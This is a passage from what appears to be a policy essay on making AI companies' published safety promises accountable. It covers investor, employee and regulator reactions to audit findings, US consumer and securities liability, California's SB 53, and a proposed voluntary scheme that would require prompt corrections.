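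Judging by how they treat polluters, investors mostly respond to expected costs, so they will care about a broken safety promise when it is likely to lead to fines, lawsuits or lost sales. One Indonesian factory owner cleaned up before selling shares, for fear that a poor rating would lower the price. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its shares should show investors' reactions more clearly than Google's or Meta's, because selling AI models is only part of those companies' much larger businesses. But a newly listed share can easily move by more than 1.58 per cent in a day for no clear reason, so researchers would need several published findings to tell a reaction from noise.

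Staff at AI companies rarely have unions like those in Johnson's study, but their skills are scarce. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back as chief executive within days. The employees had considerable leverage, but they used it against the board that was supposed to oversee the company. Staff also know things that auditors don't, and speaking up can harm them. A published finding would let an employee ask in a meeting why the company had missed a deadline without revealing anything confidential.

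Officials and legislators are the only group whose job is to protect people with no connection to the company. They can act quickly when the evidence is vivid, as Los Angeles County did over dirty restaurant kitchens and Cambodia's Labour Ministry did over the first factories on the low-compliance list. In AI, California sued OpenAI within months of the Hugging Face break-in, and Illinois has made audits compulsory. Neither step shows that officials act on audit findings, because there have been so few findings to act on. But officials can attach a penalty to a finding, which would give insurers and investors a reason to read it.

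### When a published promise becomes a legal risk

Under American consumer law, the FTC can already act against a company whose public claims are likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone. The FTC used this power in the TRUSTe case.

People who bought or sold a listed company's shares can also sue under Rule 10b-5, a US federal rule, over a false statement about an important fact or over a half-truth. They have to show, among other things, that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Saying nothing is safer for the company, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not break the part of the rule that covers misleading statements.

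An audit can increase these risks for the company that commissioned it. Suppose Larkfield is listed and tells investors each year that it tests every model before launch. In January the auditor reports privately that the team tested the wrong version of one model. If Larkfield repeats the claim in February, it can no longer say it made an honest mistake. It could publish a correction, drop the claim, or replace it with "we are committed to rigorous testing", which courts often treat as too vague to mislead anyone. The last two options lower its legal risk but leave the public knowing less. A cautious lawyer might even advise Larkfield not to have the audit.

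Liability therefore makes specific claims more believable but also rarer. California's SB 53 deals with part of this problem. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, so they can't stay silent, though they can still write a vague one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

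A voluntary scheme could close some of that gap by writing one set of commitments for all members, so that no company can soften its own. It could also require members to correct a public claim within, say, 30 days of an auditor finding it false, and it could report which members did. The scheme can't protect members from lawsuits, but legislators could protect those who make prompt and accurate corrections. That protection should not cover the original breach, or Larkfield could sell an untested model and escape the consequences by admitting it.
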